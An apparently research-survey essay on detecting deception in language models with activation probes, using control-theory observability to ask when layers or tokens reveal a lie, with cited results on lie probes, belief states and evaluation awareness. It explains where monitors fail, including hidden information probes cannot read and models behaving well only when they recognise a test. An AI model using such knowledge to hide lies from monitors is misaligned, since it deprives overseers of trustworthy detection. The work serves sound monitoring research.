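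The theorem is about average loss, so a linear score can still be useful in other ways. The score x₁ − x₂ is 0 for both honest vectors, 2 for one kind of lie and −2 for the other. Flagging every score above 1 catches half of the lies with no false alarms. The AUROC is still 0.5, because the other half of the lies score below every honest answer. Logistic training would never produce this probe, because its confident errors on one kind of lie add at least as much loss as its correct answers on the other remove. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that equal means do not force every linear score to an AUROC of 0.5. But a probe trained to the optimum with logistic loss outputs a constant, so its AUROC on the training data is exactly 0.5.

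A narrow training set can hide the problem. If the true answer to every training question is yes, t is always 1, and the probe can identify lies perfectly by reading a. The same probe is wrong on every question whose true answer is no. In chest X-rays, He and colleagues found a milder case. They used the *LEACE* method to equalise the average image vectors of patients with and without a chest tube. A probe trained on all the patients then did worse at detecting tubes than guessing from the diagnosis alone, but tubes remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

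### How a lie becomes linearly readable

Real models may store more than t and a. Suppose a third coordinate, r, is 1 when the prompt tells the model to lie and −1 when it tells the model to be honest, and that the model always obeys. The middle layer is then (t, a, r). The average vector is (0, 0, 1) for lies and (0, 0, −1) for honest answers, so a linear probe that reads only r separates them perfectly. Such a coordinate is plausible because the model needs the instruction to compute its answer, a = −rt. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues label the examples in their instruction-pair training set by this kind of instruction. But if a model lies without being told to, r stays at −1 and a probe that relies on r misses the lie.

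A model could also compute the product itself. For two yes-or-no features, the product amounts to the exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of them is true. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites a 2024 observation by Marks that XORs of features are often linearly readable in language models, and examines a small artificial network where this happens. In that network, reading one input feature takes weights of up to 4 on the groups of neurons, while reading the XOR takes weights of up to 13.3. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so it would favour a single feature over the XOR if both fit the training labels.

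Even when a truth value is linearly readable, the same direction may not mean the same thing at every layer. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, separately under honest and lying system prompts. In the early-middle layers, many probes trained under one prompt worked almost as well under the other. After an intermediate layer, the two sets of probes pointed in opposite directions. One explanation is that the model, when prompted to lie, first estimates the truth and then negates it around layers 19 to 23. In the toy model's terms, the same direction would hold *t* in earlier layers and *a* in later ones, and neither value alone shows whether the model is lying.

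Training can push a model to make a label easy to read if the label helps it predict later text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) demonstrates this with artificial data in which each training example contains two statements. Usually both are correct, but in a small share of examples, noise corrupts both. A model can predict the second statement better if it infers from the first whether the example is reliable. The model trained on this data developed a linear separation between true and false statements like the one found in large language models. By the same reasoning, we should expect a lie that affects the rest of the conversation to leave a clearer linear trace than one that doesn't.

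### Do nonlinear probes find lies that linear ones miss?

The toy model suggests replacing linear probes with nonlinear ones. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested this on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, an open model, at layers 20% and 66% of the way up. Their quadratic probe adds weighted products of pairs of coordinates to the usual linear score, as the toy model requires. They trained it on existing honesty data plus examples of outright fabrication, then tested it on four other datasets of lies.

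Averaged over the four datasets and both layers, the quadratic probe had an AUROC of 0.42, logistic regression had 0.47, and a probe confined to a plane meant to separate truth from negation had 0.48. A logistic probe trained on half of each test dataset and tested on the other half averaged 0.93. This probe read the model's activations after a follow-up question, "Was your last response deceptive?", with the answer "No" already filled in, so the comparison is imperfect. It still shows that a linear probe can separate most of these lies from honest responses when trained on examples from the same dataset.

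On false denials of hazardous knowledge, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.14 at the earlier layer and 0.13 at the later one. It would score 0.5 on the toy model's middle layer. A score far below 0.5 means that the probe separates the classes well but in the wrong direction, and reversing its sign would raise 0.14 to 0.86. So the lies were linearly readable, but the probe had learned from its training data to rank them backwards. There is no obvious reason a nonlinear probe trained on the same data would avoid this.

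More flexible probes also have more parameters to fit. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a linear probe of one vector has 8,193 parameters, while a full quadratic probe has over 33 million. Moustafa and colleagues restricted their quadratic weights for this reason. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that in the extreme case where a cryptographic function computes the label, a nonlinear probe could memorise its training examples but do no better than chance on new ones.

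### Readable beyond the model's confidence

Usable information includes everything a probe can extract, even what the operator could learn from the output. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version, which counts only what a probe can extract beyond what another variable provides. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) measures something similar for a model's prediction errors. It defines a layer's observability as how well a linear probe predicts the model's loss on each token, beyond what the model's confidence and the length of the activation vector explain. In control theory, observability refers to recovering a system's state from a series of measurements.

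The loss on a token is −log of the probability that the model gave to the word or word fragment that actually came next. Carmichael's method has four steps:

1. Run a model on Wikipedia text. For each position, record the loss, the probability of the model's top choice and the length of the residual-stream vector.
2. Use linear regression to predict the loss from the other two quantities.
3. Label each position by whether its loss was higher than predicted, and train a linear probe on these labels.
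4. Compute the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss, after removing what confidence and vector length explain in both.

On GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the controls lowered the rank correlation from 0.514 to 0.289, and confidence accounted for almost all of the drop. Across 14 models from six families, the controls removed an average of 60.3% of the raw correlation, so more than half of what these probes had found was available from the models' output probabilities. Part of the rest was available there too, since the GPT-2 correlation fell to 0.211 when Carmichael also controlled for the entropy of the output distribution. Controlling for the predictions of a small network trained on the last layer, instead of entropy, lowered it to 0.140.

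Carmichael then measured nine models from Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same data with the same tokenizer. Six had controlled correlations between 0.21 and 0.38, and the other three had 0.100, 0.105 and 0.106. One of those three has 410 million parameters and the other two have 1.4 billion, so size alone does not explain the gap. All three have 24 layers and 16 attention heads, and no other Pythia model has either, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of depth and head count.

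The low-scoring models had not always been that way. Carmichael measured two models with equally wide residual streams at ten points in training, eight of which appear here:

| Training step | Pythia 1B (16 layers, 8 heads) | Pythia 1.4B (24 layers, 16 heads) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.315 | 0.297 |
| 1,000 | 0.303 | 0.314 |
| 4,000 | 0.226 | 0.254 |
| 16,000 | 0.134 | 0.123 |
| 32,000 | 0.252 | 0.113 |
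| 64,000 | 0.257 | 0.214 |
| 128,000 | 0.206 | 0.125 |
| 143,000 (end) | 0.246 | 0.106 |

The larger model ended up better at predicting text, so the signal disappeared while the model was improving. It didn't decline steadily, though. At step 64,000 the larger model's signal was back above 0.21, the level Carmichael counts as healthy, so a study that stopped there would have reported no collapse. The title's claim about architecture also holds only within one training recipe. Mistral 7B scored 0.313 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.093, although they have the same number of layers and heads and the same vector width.

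Small nonlinear probes did not recover the lost signal. With tuned settings, two-layer networks raised the correlation by at most 0.07 in the healthy models and 0.043 in the collapsed ones, where the highest correlation was 0.172. This rules out a simple nonlinear encoding like the toy model's. The information may still be there, because the vectors should still identify the text, and a much stronger probe could use the text to make its own prediction.

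The probes estimate how badly a model predicts the next token of text that other people wrote. This doesn't measure deception, because a model can lie in words it finds easy to predict. Carmichael also applied the probes to answers that three chat models gave to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Among confidently worded answers, the probes barely distinguished wrong from right, with AUROCs of 0.499, 0.556 and 0.568. The paper lists deception as a target for future tests. The results so far show that training can make a signal unreadable, but not that this happens to signs of lying.

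The practical gain was modest even for ordinary errors. When the probe and a confidence monitor each flagged 10% of tokens on GPT-2, the errors that only the probe caught made up 10.8% of all errors. A random ranking in place of the probe would have caught 8.1%. At a 20% flag rate, the figures were 14.9% and 13.0%.

### How much training data a probe needs

A probe trained on too few examples can fit them perfectly and still fail on new ones. A linear probe on vectors of 8,192 numbers can fit any labelling of up to 8,193 vectors, even a random one, unless the vectors happen to be arranged in some special way. Testing the probe on new examples is the only way to tell whether it has learned anything. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating usable information from N examples. For common types of probe, the bound shrinks at a rate of about 1/√N, so halving it takes four times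 as much data. The bound is looser for more flexible probes.

Too little data can also make a readable signal seem absent. Carmichael trained probes on different amounts of text from Qwen 2.5 0.5B, whose vectors have 896 numbers. The controlled correlation stayed at about 0.15 with up to 450 tokens per number, rose to 0.215 with 600 (roughly 540,000 tokens in total), and reached 0.248 with 1,000. At the smallest amount, repeated training runs agreed closely on an estimate that was too low, so agreement between runs doesn't show that a probe had enough data. The kind of text also mattered. On Qwen 2.5 7B, a probe trained on Wikipedia had a correlation of 0.191 on general web text, while one trained on the web text had −0.029.

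Probes for broader properties of a conversation can need far fewer examples. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could injure someone, and replies that failed to follow the user's instruction. The probes read layer 32 of Gemma-3-27B-IT and were trained on between 10 and 590 conversations written by other language models. When the generating models were told what kinds of conversation to write, the high-stakes probes stopped improving noticeably after 110 to 170 examples, and most of the harm probes after 110 to 350. The instruction probes needed at least 350, and some were still improving at 590.

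The difference came mostly from how well a probe trained on one kind of example worked on the others. Probes for all three properties reached half of their eventual gain on any single kind of conversation after about 7 to 11 examples of that kind. But a high-stakes probe trained on one kind had an AUROC of 0.98 on the other kinds, compared with 0.80 for an instruction probe. The six kinds of instruction failure included refusing without good reason, contradicting a source the user had supplied and embellishing a text, and training a probe to recognise one gave limited help with the rest. When Checkervarty trained the same type of probe directly on the test distributions, AUROCs averaged about 0.98 for all three properties, so the layer was linearly readable in every case and the weaker probes had lacked suitable examples.

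Checkervarty did not test deception, but contradicting a supplied source is close to a contextual falsehood. Moustafa and colleagues also found that their lie probes transferred badly between datasets. If lies behave like instruction failures, a few dozen examples of each kind of lie should help a probe more than thousands of examples of one kind.

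## When do several readings reveal what one reading cannot?

A monitor can record several layers, or the same layer at several tokens, and combine the results. Whether this helps depends on what each reading leaves out. Engineers have long had this problem, because most machines have more moving parts than sensors. Control theory, the mathematics of regulating machines by feedback, has an exact test for simple cases, based on the concept of observability that Rudolf Kálmán introduced around 1960.

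### The rank test

Suppose that the state of a system is a list of n numbers, x, which changes in steps, and that sensors report weighted sums of these numbers, y:

x(k+1) = Ax(k), y(k) = Cx(k).

The observer knows the matrices A and C but not the state. The system is observable if the readings are enough to work out the starting state x(0). After k steps the state is A^k x(0), so the successive readings are Cx(0), CAx(0), CA²x(0) and so on. Stacking the matrices in front of x(0) gives the observability matrix

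O = [C; CA; CA²; …; CA^(n−1)],

with semicolons between the blocks of rows. The system is observable exactly when O has rank n, which means that n of its rows are linearly independent. If the rank is lower, some nonzero vector v satisfies Ov = 0, and the starting states x(0) and x(0) + v produce the same readings forever. Readings after the nth add nothing, because A^n is always a weighted sum of lower powers of A (the Cayley–Hamilton theorem).

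For example, if A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], each step adds x₂ to x₁ and leaves x₂ unchanged. The state could describe a car, with x₁ its position and x₂ the distance it covers per step.

| Sensor | C | First reading | Second reading | O | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | [1 0] | x₁ | x₁ + x₂ | [1 0; 1 1] | 2 |
| Speed | [0 1] | x₂ | x₂ | [0 1; 0 1] | 1 |

Repeated readings can recover a hidden quantity only if it affects something the sensor measures. One position reading doesn't determine the car's speed, but a second does, because speed affects later positions and the difference between the two readings is the speed, x₂. The speed sensor gives the same reading every time, and these readings never reveal where the car is, because its position doesn't affect its speed.

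The test gives a yes or no, but noise makes the practical answer a matter of degree. If each position reading has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the estimated speed has an error of √2σ. Changing the upper-right entry of A to 0.01 leaves the rank at 2 but raises the error to about 141σ. The toy model had the same problem when its late layer kept only a tiny trace of the truth, ε.

### Recovering one fact

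A lie detector has no use for all 8,192 numbers in a residual-stream vector. It needs one fact about them. For this situation control theory has a weaker requirement, functional observability, which Montanari, Duan and colleagues (2022) set out in *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks*. Let z = Fx be the quantity of interest, where F may have a single row. The readings determine z if and only if

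rank [O; F] = rank O.

The readings determine z only if appending the rows of F to the observability matrix O doesn't raise its rank, which means every row of F is a weighted sum of rows of O. The same weighted sums of the readings then give z. Otherwise, there is a vector v with Ov = 0 but Fv ≠ 0, and two states that differ by v give identical readings but different values of z. The car with a speed sensor passes this test for F = [0 1] and fails it for F = [1 0]. When F is the identity matrix, the test is the one for ordinary observability.

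Montanari and colleagues give an example of a network with ten variables and two sensors. An observer, which in engineering means a program that estimates the state as readings arrive, would have to track the eight unmeasured variables to reconstruct the full state, but only two to estimate a single target variable. Without one of the sensors, the observer can still recover the target, but it has to track seven variables. In another of their examples, the sensors determine the target even though they cannot determine the full state.

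Similarly, a monitor that keeps one probe score per layer gets at most 80 numbers from an 80-layer model. These are too few to recover an arbitrary state vector with 8,192 entries, but they may still determine the one quantity the monitor is meant to track. The rank condition covers only linear functions, so that quantity must be a weighted sum of the state's entries. In the toy model, the bits t and a are weighted sums of this kind, but the lie is not, because it depends on their product.

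### Layers as time steps

To apply these ideas to a transformer, one can treat depth as time and each layer as one step. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, do this for the residual-stream vector of a single token. They write the step as

h(ℓ+1) = F(h(ℓ), u(ℓ)),

where u(ℓ) is what attention adds and F is now a nonlinear function. For small changes, the Jacobian J(ℓ) takes the place of A. It is the matrix of partial derivatives of the vector at layer ℓ+1 with respect to the vector at layer ℓ. With u fixed, a small change δ at layer 0 becomes J(ℓ−1) … J(1)J(0)δ at layer ℓ. If a monitor reads C(ℓ)h(ℓ) at each layer, the observability matrix becomes

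O = [C(0); C(1)J(0); C(2)J(1)J(0); …].

Full rank then means that any small change in the starting vector changes at least one reading. This is a weaker guarantee than in the linear case, because two starting vectors that are far apart could still give the same readings. The Jacobians also depend on the activations, so the rank may differ between prompts. Robert Hermann and Arthur Krener extended the rank test to nonlinear systems in 1977, and *Formulation and Learning Of The Forecasting Problem* (2026) restates their condition. But according to *When do World Models Successfully Learn Dynamical Systems?* (2025), such conditions are hard to verify in all but the simplest examples.

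Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed the Jacobians of three language models on 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text and multiplied them together. They measured how many directions the product preserves by its effective rank,

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of the i-th squared singular value in the total. (Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches different directions.) For Llama 3.1 8B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for the whole stack. For Gemma 4 E4B, the whole stack had an effective rank of 5.9.

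Most differences between early vectors therefore have little effect on the final vector, at least through this path. A monitor would have trouble reading them at the last layer but not at an early one. The collapse is partly due to architecture, although Fernando and Guitchounts attribute it to training instead. In an untrained copy of OLMo 3 7B, the effective rank already fell from about 4,006 for the last layer to 326 for the stack. Training lowered the stack's effective rank to about 42.

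Saying that "seven of 4,096 directions survive" also overstates the result. A matrix that keeps one direction at full size and shrinks the other 4,095 a thousandfold has an effective rank of about 1.06, but its ordinary rank is still 4,096, so a perfectly precise monitor could undo the shrinking. Fernando and Guitchounts passed each token's vector through the layers with no other tokens to attend to, but in normal use, information can move from one token's vector to another's and come back.

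### Where the comparison with linear systems fails

Information moving between tokens is a problem for this whole approach. Suppose something pushes the car by an unknown amount u between the two position readings. Their difference is now x₂ + u, and the observer cannot tell how much of it is speed and how much is the push. For a monitor that follows a single token, attention adds an unknown input like this at every layer. Something new in a later reading may have been hidden in the earlier vector, or it may have just arrived from another token. Dhor and Chen mention the alternative of treating the vectors of all tokens as one large state. That state is the layer slice, which has no outside inputs.

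Layers also differ, so there is no single matrix A whose powers describe the whole stack. Dhor and Chen approximate one by replacing the activations with a fixed set of functions of them, chosen so that a linear rule predicts their values at the next layer. They prove that, under their assumptions, data determine the eigenvalues of this rule. But the corresponding directions were worse than ordinary principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) at predicting the effects of disabling parts of the model, so a well-defined linear description of the layers is not necessarily useful for monitoring.

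The comparison with control theory fails most clearly for a probe that reads a complete vector. Its C is the identity matrix, which has rank n by itself, so one reading already determines the state at that layer and token. A second sensor would add no information in the textbook system, so extra layers can help such a monitor only for reasons that system leaves out.

### When extra layers help

One such reason is that a monitor often does not keep complete vectors. If it stores only a probe's score, it has one projection from each layer. Several projections together can determine a quantity that none of them determines alone, as the two position readings did for speed.

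Overwriting is another such case. In the toy model, neither the early vector, (t, 0), nor the late vector, (0, a), can be used to detect lies on its own. A monitor that reads both gets (t, 0, 0, a) and can tell every lie from every honest answer, so the total variation distance rises from 0 to 1. To do so, it has to multiply t by a. A logistic probe trained on the four numbers would still fail, because honest answers and lies both average to (0, 0, 0, 0).

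Information can also sit at other tokens. In the earlier example, the password reaches the last token only at layer 60. A monitor that reads that token at layer 40 could find the password by also reading layer 60, or by reading more tokens at layer 40. Once it has the complete slice at layer 40, higher layers can only make the information easier to read.

A neighbouring layer will often add little even to a linear probe. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Razzhigaev and colleagues that a linear map turns one layer's vectors almost perfectly into the next layer's. If the map were perfect, with h(ℓ+1) = Mh(ℓ), the score of any probe w at the later layer would be

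w·Mh(ℓ) = (Mᵀw)·h(ℓ),

which is the score of another linear probe at the earlier layer. Combining the two layers would gain nothing. Any benefit has to come from the small part that the linear map misses, or from layers further apart. That small part could still matter, since a fit to all of a model's activations can be excellent while missing a rare signal such as a lie.

### Tokens as time steps

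Successive tokens in the text can also serve as time steps. Viewed this way, some language models are linear systems with inputs. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, keeps a state of fixed size and updates it with each token. The survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) describes variants of Mamba designed to be observable, so that their outputs fully reflect the state.

A transformer's state is the KV cache, which grows with every token. The Jacobian from one token's cache to the next therefore has more rows than columns, and a product of these Jacobians describes how a small change in the cache affects later entries. The model doesn't overwrite old entries as it processes tokens, unlike activations across layers, so their part of each Jacobian is the identity matrix unless the software deletes them. An old entry can have no visible effect for a long time because no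 later token attends to it. Randomly sampling the next token interrupts the product, since a small change in probabilities usually leaves the chosen token the same but occasionally switches it. An observer who sees the text can treat each chosen token as a known input.

In *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) use control theory to ask what an observer can work out from a model's outputs without access to its activations. They define the state as the tokens that fill the context window. At each step, the oldest token drops out and the model adds its latest output at the end. The model is observable if its outputs determine the initial state, and reconstructible if they determine the current state.

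By the first theorem, if the rules for computing and choosing outputs are deterministic, an observer can reconstruct the last t tokens of the state after t steps, and the entire state after C steps. This is because each new entry in the window is a token the observer has just seen, and after C steps the window contains only such tokens. A corollary is that if the full context is visible from the start, the outputs also determine the initial state, up to prompts that the model treats identically.

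The second theorem concerns models that feed a continuous vector back into themselves instead of a word. Liu and colleagues state that some of these models are neither observable nor reconstructible. Read literally, this conflicts with the first theorem, because their feedback rule, which multiplies the output by a fixed matrix, is also deterministic. An observer who saw the output could therefore compute every entry in the window. The two theorems are compatible if the observer sees only words. For example, each fed-back vector could have a visible part, which determines the next word, and a hidden part, which the model copies forward and never uses. No amount of text would reveal the hidden part, just as the speed sensor never revealed the car's position. The theorem shows only that such models exist, not that a trained model would carry hidden information this way.

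Hidden instructions cause a similar difficulty in ordinary models. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B a one-token system prompt that the user could not see, chosen from 100 candidates, and had the models always pick the most probable next word. After up to 100 words of output, the largest group of candidates that had produced identical text contained 35% of the candidates for GPT-2 and 20% for LLaMA-2-7B. When the hidden prompt was instead an average of ten token embeddings, the shares were 70% and 15%. On GPT-2, a user prompt optimised to expose the differences reduced the largest group to about 1% of 1,000 candidates, but some candidates were still indistinguishable.

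These results apply to a user, who sees one chosen word per step. An operator who records activations has much more information, since different prompts almost always produce different vectors. The theorems are about recovering the state, which here means the text. Someone with the text and the weights can recompute every activation, but still has to decide which activations indicate a lie.

### Belief states

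Whether one layer of a trained transformer holds everything that matters is easiest to test on artificial data, where researchers know exactly what the model should compute. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between a few hidden states and emits a token with each move. An observer who sees only the tokens cannot know the hidden state for certain. The best they can do is keep a probability for each state, which together form the belief state, η. When token x appears, Bayes' rule gives the new belief state

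η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)1),

where entry (i, j) of T(x) is the probability of emitting x and moving from state i to state j, and 1 is a column of ones that makes the denominator the total probability of x. The belief state is a sufficient statistic for predicting all later tokens.

The Mess3 process has three hidden states and three tokens, and its possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. The RRXOR (Random-Random-XOR) process repeatedly emits two random bits followed by their exclusive or. It has five hidden states, and an observer who starts without knowing the position in the cycle can reach 36 different belief states.

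In Mess3, different belief states always give different probabilities for the next token, but in RRXOR they often give the same ones. An observer who knows that a new cycle is about to start expects 0 or 1 with equal probability, as does one who knows that the first random bit was 0 and one who knows that it was 1. They disagree only about the token after that, which will match the second bit if the first was 0 and be its opposite if the first was 1. A network that outputs next-token probabilities could drop these distinctions just before the output, but it can't discard them altogether, because the prediction one token later depends on them.

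Shai and colleagues trained a separate transformer on each process, with four layers, 64 numbers per token and a context of ten tokens. They then fed in every possible sequence, recorded the residual stream a at every position, and used linear regression to find the matrix W and vector c that best satisfied

b ≈ Wa + c,

where b is the correct belief state. For Mess3, the final layer was enough, and the regression reproduced the fractal in detail. For RRXOR, the final layer did not give a good match, and neither did any other single layer. When the team joined the vectors from all layers into one long vector, the regression recovered the 36 belief states.

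They also checked whether this geometry merely reflected next-token predictions. For every pair of belief states, they measured the distance between the corresponding points recovered from the RRXOR network. These distances matched those between the true belief states with an R² (the share of variation that a fit explains) of 0.95, but matched the distances between next-token probabilities with an R² of only 0.31. Both values come from the combined layers, so they don't compare all layers with one. The evidence that single layers fail is their larger regression error.

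### Could the regression have produced the result?

The comparison of distances is weaker evidence than it looks, because the regression had already moved the points as close as possible to the true belief states. We should therefore expect a high R² with the true distances. Given that close match, the 0.31 mostly reflects RRXOR itself, in which belief states that are far apart often predict the same next token.

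The combined vector also gives the regression 256 inputs instead of 64. Extra inputs can never worsen a least-squares fit on the data it was fitted to, because the regression can set their weights to zero. The dataset was also small, since RRXOR allows only 1,046 distinct sequences of one to ten tokens, about four for each of the 256 inputs. If the activations had been random numbers unrelated to the beliefs, 64 inputs would have explained about 6% of the variation by chance and 256 inputs about 24%, which is still far too little to recover the geometry.

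Even in an untrained network, though, activations are functions of the same few tokens that determine the belief state, not random numbers. A large enough collection of arbitrary functions can approximate the one that gives the belief state, so a probe's success can be misleading. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a simple probe on activations from a language model with random weights predicted the sentiment of held-out film reviews with better than trivial accuracy. The paper recommends also running every analysis on a randomised copy of the network.

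Shai and colleagues have partial evidence of this kind for RRXOR. The regression error fell during training as the network got better at predicting tokens. The regression had the same number of inputs throughout, so extra dimensions cannot account for the improvement. But their tests on held-out data and with shuffled belief states cover only Mess3. A more direct test for RRXOR would compress the combined vector to 64 numbers before the regression, or repeat the layer-by-layer comparison on an untrained network.

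The use of linear regression may also explain why single-layer readings failed. A layer could hold the belief state in a form that no weighted sum can recover, as the toy model's middle layer holds the lie. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. They did not try nonlinear probes on single layers. Their experiment shows that linearly usable information about the belief state was spread over several layers of one small network, but not that any layer lacked the information.

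The explanation is also incomplete. It accounts for why the final layer lacks the full geometry, since the network no longer needs distinctions there that don't affect the next token, but not why every middle layer lacks it too. Perhaps the network overwrites some parts of the belief state before it has finished computing others.

### Later experiments

Later work has confirmed the Mess3 result more firmly than the RRXOR one. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on Mess3 and analyzed its activations with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation without using the correct belief states. The fractal still appeared, so for Mess3 it does not come from fitting the activations to those belief states.

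Piotrowski and colleagues found the correct belief-state fractal only at the end of the layer. Between the attention step and the feed-forward step, they found a different fractal. Bayes' rule updates the belief one token at a time, each update depending on the last, but attention has to process all past tokens at once. It therefore adds up a separate correction for each token, with weights that shrink with distance. In the network they examined most closely, the weight fell by a factor of 0.55 per token. The feed-forward step then turned this approximation into the correct belief state. A monitor reading the activations between the two steps would have found a systematically distorted belief state, half a layer before the correct one appeared.

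A single layer is also enough for some more complicated processes. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) extends the theory to data from several independent processes. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studies two processes that influence each other. A linear probe at the last layer recovered the belief states of both with an R² of at least 0.992.

In the largest test so far, *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. The language models had no special training for this and had to infer the process from the sequence. At each layer, the team trained a linear probe on 1,000 late positions and tested it on 4,000 others. The best layer gave an R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model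 and process.

In many of these processes, the next-token prediction does not fully determine the belief state, which was the suspected cause of the trouble in RRXOR. Processes in the Wing family, for example, have three hidden states but only two tokens, so the next-token prediction is a single number while the belief state takes two numbers to describe. The probes recovered more about the belief state than the correct next-token probabilities could explain, including in late layers. So a model can retain information that the next token does not require, and a probe can read it from a single layer. However, Balcells and colleagues did not test RRXOR, and their models use thousands of numbers per token instead of 64. It is unclear whether the process or the size of the network made the difference.

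A high R² also overstates what the models compute. In one control, Balcells and colleagues used sequences in which each letter was independent of the others or depended only on the one before, and measured how well the activations predicted the belief that the full process would assign to the last few letters. The R² was surprisingly high for three of the four families, so a model that only stores recent letters can look as if it tracks beliefs. But the R² was usually higher with real sequences, and the size of the gap correlated with the theory's predictions at between 0.59 and 0.86. Replacing the belief in the activations with a different one also moved the models' predictions towards those the new belief implied, while a random replacement did not.

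Nobody knows the correct belief states for natural text, so researchers have to search for the geometry without them. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for groups of features that form a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. This shape can also arise without a mixture of beliefs, when each feature covers a different range of some other variable. Prediction and intervention both supported the belief interpretation in only one group, and the paper treats even that result as preliminary.

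## Do monitors that read several layers detect more deception?

Combining activations from all the layers helped a linear probe recover belief states in one small network. A lie detector would benefit similarly only if signs of lying are spread across several layers, or if nobody knows in advance which layer shows them best.

### Where the signal is easiest to read

The earliest work on probes, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), reported that an image classifier's classes become steadily easier to separate with depth. The paper attributes this to training, which forces the last layer to separate the classes linearly. Nobody trains a language model to output whether it is lying, so there is no such reason to expect the last layer to be best for lie detection.

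In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes worked best in the middle layers, where they usually reported what the model knew, regardless of what it output. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those in its training set. In the toy model's terms, these probes read the truth, t, before the answer, a, displaced it. A monitor still has to compare the two to detect a lie, but it can take the answer from the transcript instead of from a second layer.

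For other properties, the best layer can change with model size. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) studied whether activations distinguish test prompts from real use. This matters because a model that recognises a test could behave well only while being tested. At each layer, Manek took the difference between the mean activations for evaluation and deployment prompts, using 203 pairs, then used that difference to rank 400 items from another dataset.

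| Model | Best layer, as a share of depth | AUROC at that layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 33% | 0.711 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 96% | 0.791 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 97% | 0.792 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56% | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2% | 0.754 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 3% | 0.730 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 89% | 0.756 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 0.660 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 30% | 0.586 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 0.873 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43% | 0.694 |

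In Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the best layer was late in most of the smaller models and early in the largest ones. In both Llama models, it was near the middle. Manek tentatively suggests that larger models encode the distinction more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt that is already available in early layers.

The result for Qwen 14B does not fit this explanation. The model has 48 layers, so 2% of the depth is the first layer, and Manek recorded the vector that enters each layer. At the first layer, that vector is the token's embedding, which contains nothing about the rest of the prompt. Averaging a linear score over the embeddings amounts to a weighted word count. This score can separate the two kinds of prompt if they use different vocabulary, but that separation is not evidence that the model has recognised a test. A little noise can also move the peak to a distant layer when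 many layers score almost equally well.

The shift towards early layers is not a general rule either. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) tested how well probes could read facts about a word's spelling, such as its last letter, in 16 models from seven families. When the prompt asked for the fact, decodability at the answer position had a local peak about 10% of the way through the layers, which was similar in models of every size. Decodability rose again past the halfway point, much more strongly in larger models.

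Fine-tuning can make two kinds of answer separable almost from the start of the network. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, made two variants of each of five models, training one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. In four models, a linear probe told the variants apart with an AUROC of 1.000 within the first three layers. Because AUROC cannot exceed 1, Zolfaghari also measured the distance between the two groups of activations relative to their spread. This ratio generally grew with depth and reached 767 at layer 42, the last layer of Gemma 2 9B.

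That direction may have little to do with lying. The probe compares two differently trained networks, and in a control experiment a probe could detect fine-tuning from layer 1 with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, whatever the training data contained. Zolfaghari found this trace of fine-tuning largely distinct from the honesty-related direction, but paraphrasing the questions reduced that direction's AUROC to near chance. Zolfaghari also does not claim that the models still knew the right answers.

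Work on hallucination, in which a model makes up an answer without necessarily representing it as false, has not found one best layer either. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) trained probes at five depths and found useful information throughout the network. The best layer varied by model and task, but intermediate layers were consistently among the best.

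### Ways to combine layers

The simplest method is to train a separate probe at each layer and average the scores. This reduces noise, but only to the extent that the layers make different errors. Take the earlier example of normal scores, in which lies score 2 standard deviations higher than honest answers on average. If k layers are all this good and their errors have correlation ρ, averaging multiplies the standard deviation by

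√((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k).

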